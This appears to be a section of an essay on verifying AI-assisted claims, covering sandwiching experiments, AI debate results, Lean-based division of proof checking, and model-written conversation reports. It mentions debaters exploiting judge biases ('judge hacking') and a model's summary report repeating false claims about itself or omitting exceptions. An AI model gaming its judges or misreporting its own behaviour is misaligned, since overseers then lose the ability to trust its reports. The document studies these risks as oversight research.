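These checks don't explain why such a map exists. Tao (2026) writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant could have up to 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them give only 360 numbers to adjust. A blind search would be very unlikely to find a combination that works.

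Others had already explained the example in geometric terms. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote a version that uses little algebraic geometry and as few seemingly miraculous steps as possible, though a few remain. Understanding the example took separate work, but not much time, since Tao published his version the day after the announcement. Each version of the explanation left less to coincidence than the bare formula did, so understanding came in degrees, which a test with only right and wrong answers would not measure.

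### Non-experts with an expert's answer key

Most claims about medicine, policy or history can't be written in Lean. To find out whether AI can help people judge such claims, researchers give participants questions that experts can answer but the participants can't answer on their own. The participants work with an AI system, and the researchers score their answers against the experts' answers. This design is often called sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'.

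Some experiments use hidden information instead of experts. The AI systems can read a story that the participant can't see, and the participant has to answer a question about it. Anyone who has read the story knows the answer. This is cheaper than recruiting experts, but the participant's disadvantage is unusually easy to remove, because one quotation from the story may settle the question, whereas a quotation from a medical textbook may not help someone without the training to interpret it.

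The evaluator also needs to know how well the participants and the AI system each do alone. Suppose participants get 55% right alone and 75% with the AI system, which gets 90% right alone. They have improved, but they would have done better by copying its answers.

The main weakness of the design is that researchers can test a method only on questions where an expert has the answer, although they want to know whether it works when no expert does. A method that works on today's expert questions might fail on harder ones.

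### Debates before human judges

Researchers have used this design mainly to test debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who doesn't know the right answer decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer chosen at random, which is the wrong one half the time.

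In a 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text. Two later experiments used questions about which people may already hold false beliefs.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, which experts had verified against scientific articles. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each participant judged a single question. In both experiments, people answered before and after hearing the arguments:

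| Experiment | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, with a weighted vote among judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate did better than consultancy in both, but the advantage depends on how bad the adviser is. From the results that Rahman and colleagues published, we can calculate that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the single adviser was right, and about 37% of the time when it was wrong. If q is the share of questions on which the adviser is right, consultancy matches the 70% accuracy of debate when

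84q + 37(1 − q) = 70, so q ≈ 0.70

If people reacted the same way, an adviser that was right more than 70% of the time would therefore have helped them more than a debate. Most current models would probably be right that often on questions about COVID-19. But debate is meant to protect people from an adviser that argues well for a wrong answer, and perhaps nobody knows how often that happens. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

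The more recent experiment is also less conclusive than the 16-point gain suggests. Of the 92 judges, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy after the debate runs from about 47% to 68%, so they may have done no better than chance. They also started 10 points below the consultancy group, and if they were guessing, their accuracy would tend to move back towards 50% when they guessed again.

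Debate has failed to help under several conditions:

- In early experiments, short debates did not make judges more accurate when they lacked full access to the information.
- When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.
- One study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
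- Among people with sceptical views about COVID-19, the 4.7-point advantage over consultancy was not significant.
- When language models acted as judges, the results were mixed. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant.

(The first three come from Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work.) Debaters may also learn to exploit a judge's biases, which researchers call judge hacking. Some debaters have already done this when trained with a language model as the judge.

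A judge can pick the right side of a debate without understanding the subject. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing this by asking some participants about a related question after the debate. For example, if a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft corrected someone's belief that such aircraft never existed, that person should also correctly answer a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They interpret this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference was far from significant (p = 1.0).

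### Dividing the work of checking

No one person checked every aspect of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. According to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Jim Halverson checked the proof, the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version, and the four people who wrote the guide studied the argument. Aaronson could then rely on their work and on Lean. Halverson's check was not independent, because he had helped lead the project at PSI.

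Proof assistants make it safer to divide the work. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao became an evangelist for AI in math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine them, confident that every piece is correct. If one person proves a lemma and another uses it, the proof assistant Lean checks that the second person uses exactly what the first proved.

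Without such a program, small doubts add up. Suppose an argument has ten parts, and a different person checks each one. If each part has a 95% chance of being correct after the check, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A second round of checks that found half of the remaining errors would raise this to 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. Neither figure includes mistakes in how the parts fit together. For instance, two people may each be right about their own part but use the same word in different senses. Someone therefore has to check the connections separately.

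### A report at the end of the conversation

People need a shared record before they can divide up the checking. Kim and colleagues discuss the objection that a conversation, unlike a heat map, leaves no shared record on which people can reach a consensus. They reply that the user can ask the model for a summary report at the end, like the notes of a meeting. Users could check their understanding against the report and have the model improve it over several drafts. Kim and colleagues admit that writing a good report isn't trivial, but point out that developers have worked a great deal on summarising.

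A written report solves part of the problem, because its text is fixed and evaluators can test it like any other explanation. But it can leave out things that mattered in the conversation. Suppose a user tries a model's stated rule on 20 examples and finds four exceptions. If the report mentions only one, readers will think the rule worked 95% of the time instead of 80%. A report may also omit an explanation that the user misunderstood at first, even though other people might make the same mistake.

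Because the same model writes the report, it can also repeat a false claim about itself and leave out the user's doubts about it. Further drafts may not correct this if their only reviewer has already accepted the claim.

Publishing the transcript with the report would let an outsider list the claims and exceptions in the conversation and count how many appear in the report. Evaluators could also give some people the report and others the transcript, and ask both groups to predict the model's behaviour. If the transcript group did better, the report would have left out something useful.

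Some omissions are reasonable. Blanc and colleagues, for example, told readers that they had left out the best constants to make the proof easier to follow. Evaluators could likewise require a model to state what its report leaves out, then compare that statement with the transcript.

Two users who question the same model will end up with different reports. Where the reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and an evaluator can look for an input on which they predict different behaviour.

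### Applying these methods to a model's own workings

Formal proof works only for precisely stated claims. A trained network is a mathematical function, so it may be possible to prove, for example, that a loan classifier never lowers an applicant's score when income rises and everything else stays the same. But proving that a model prefers honest answers would first require a formal definition of honesty.

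Physics has a similar problem. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) describes an AI system that translated 505 of 509 items from a quantum mechanics textbook into Lean and corrected 24 errors in the book. The mathematics also had to capture the physical meaning of the text, so the system kept the postulates of quantum mechanics separate from the mathematics. Physicists broadly agree on those postulates, but interpretability researchers have no agreed postulates that connect the numbers in a network with words like "honest".

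Counterexamples are useful for checking claims about models, as they are in mathematics. A single clear exception refutes a model's self-report that it always prefers short answers, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. As with the Jacobian conjecture, the person checking doesn't have to understand why the counterexample works. But failing to find a counterexample proves little when the model accepts any text as input.

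Researchers can only partly rely on an expert's answers to check interpretability results, because nobody is an expert on the inner workings of a new model. They can check predictions against the model's behaviour, as AlphaZero's moves were used to check the grandmasters' answers, but this doesn't show whether a stated reason is faithful. To test faithfulness, they need a planted fault or an experiment that changes the supposed cause.

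Debate is harder to apply to interpretability. It seems to help only when the debaters have more information than the judge, and models have little information about the causes of their own behavior. Two copies of a model could argue about why it behaved as it did and both be wrong. Debate might be more useful if each side had to propose an experiment on the model that would support its case, and the judge saw the results. Researchers could try this first on models with planted faults, because they would know which side is right.

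People can easily divide the work of checking a report as long as each claim can be tested separately. One person could check whether a model detects flattery in a prompt, and another whether it gives longer answers to friendly users. But if the report concludes that flattery makes the answers longer, neither check tests that, so a third person would have to add flattery to otherwise identical prompts and compare the lengths of the answers.
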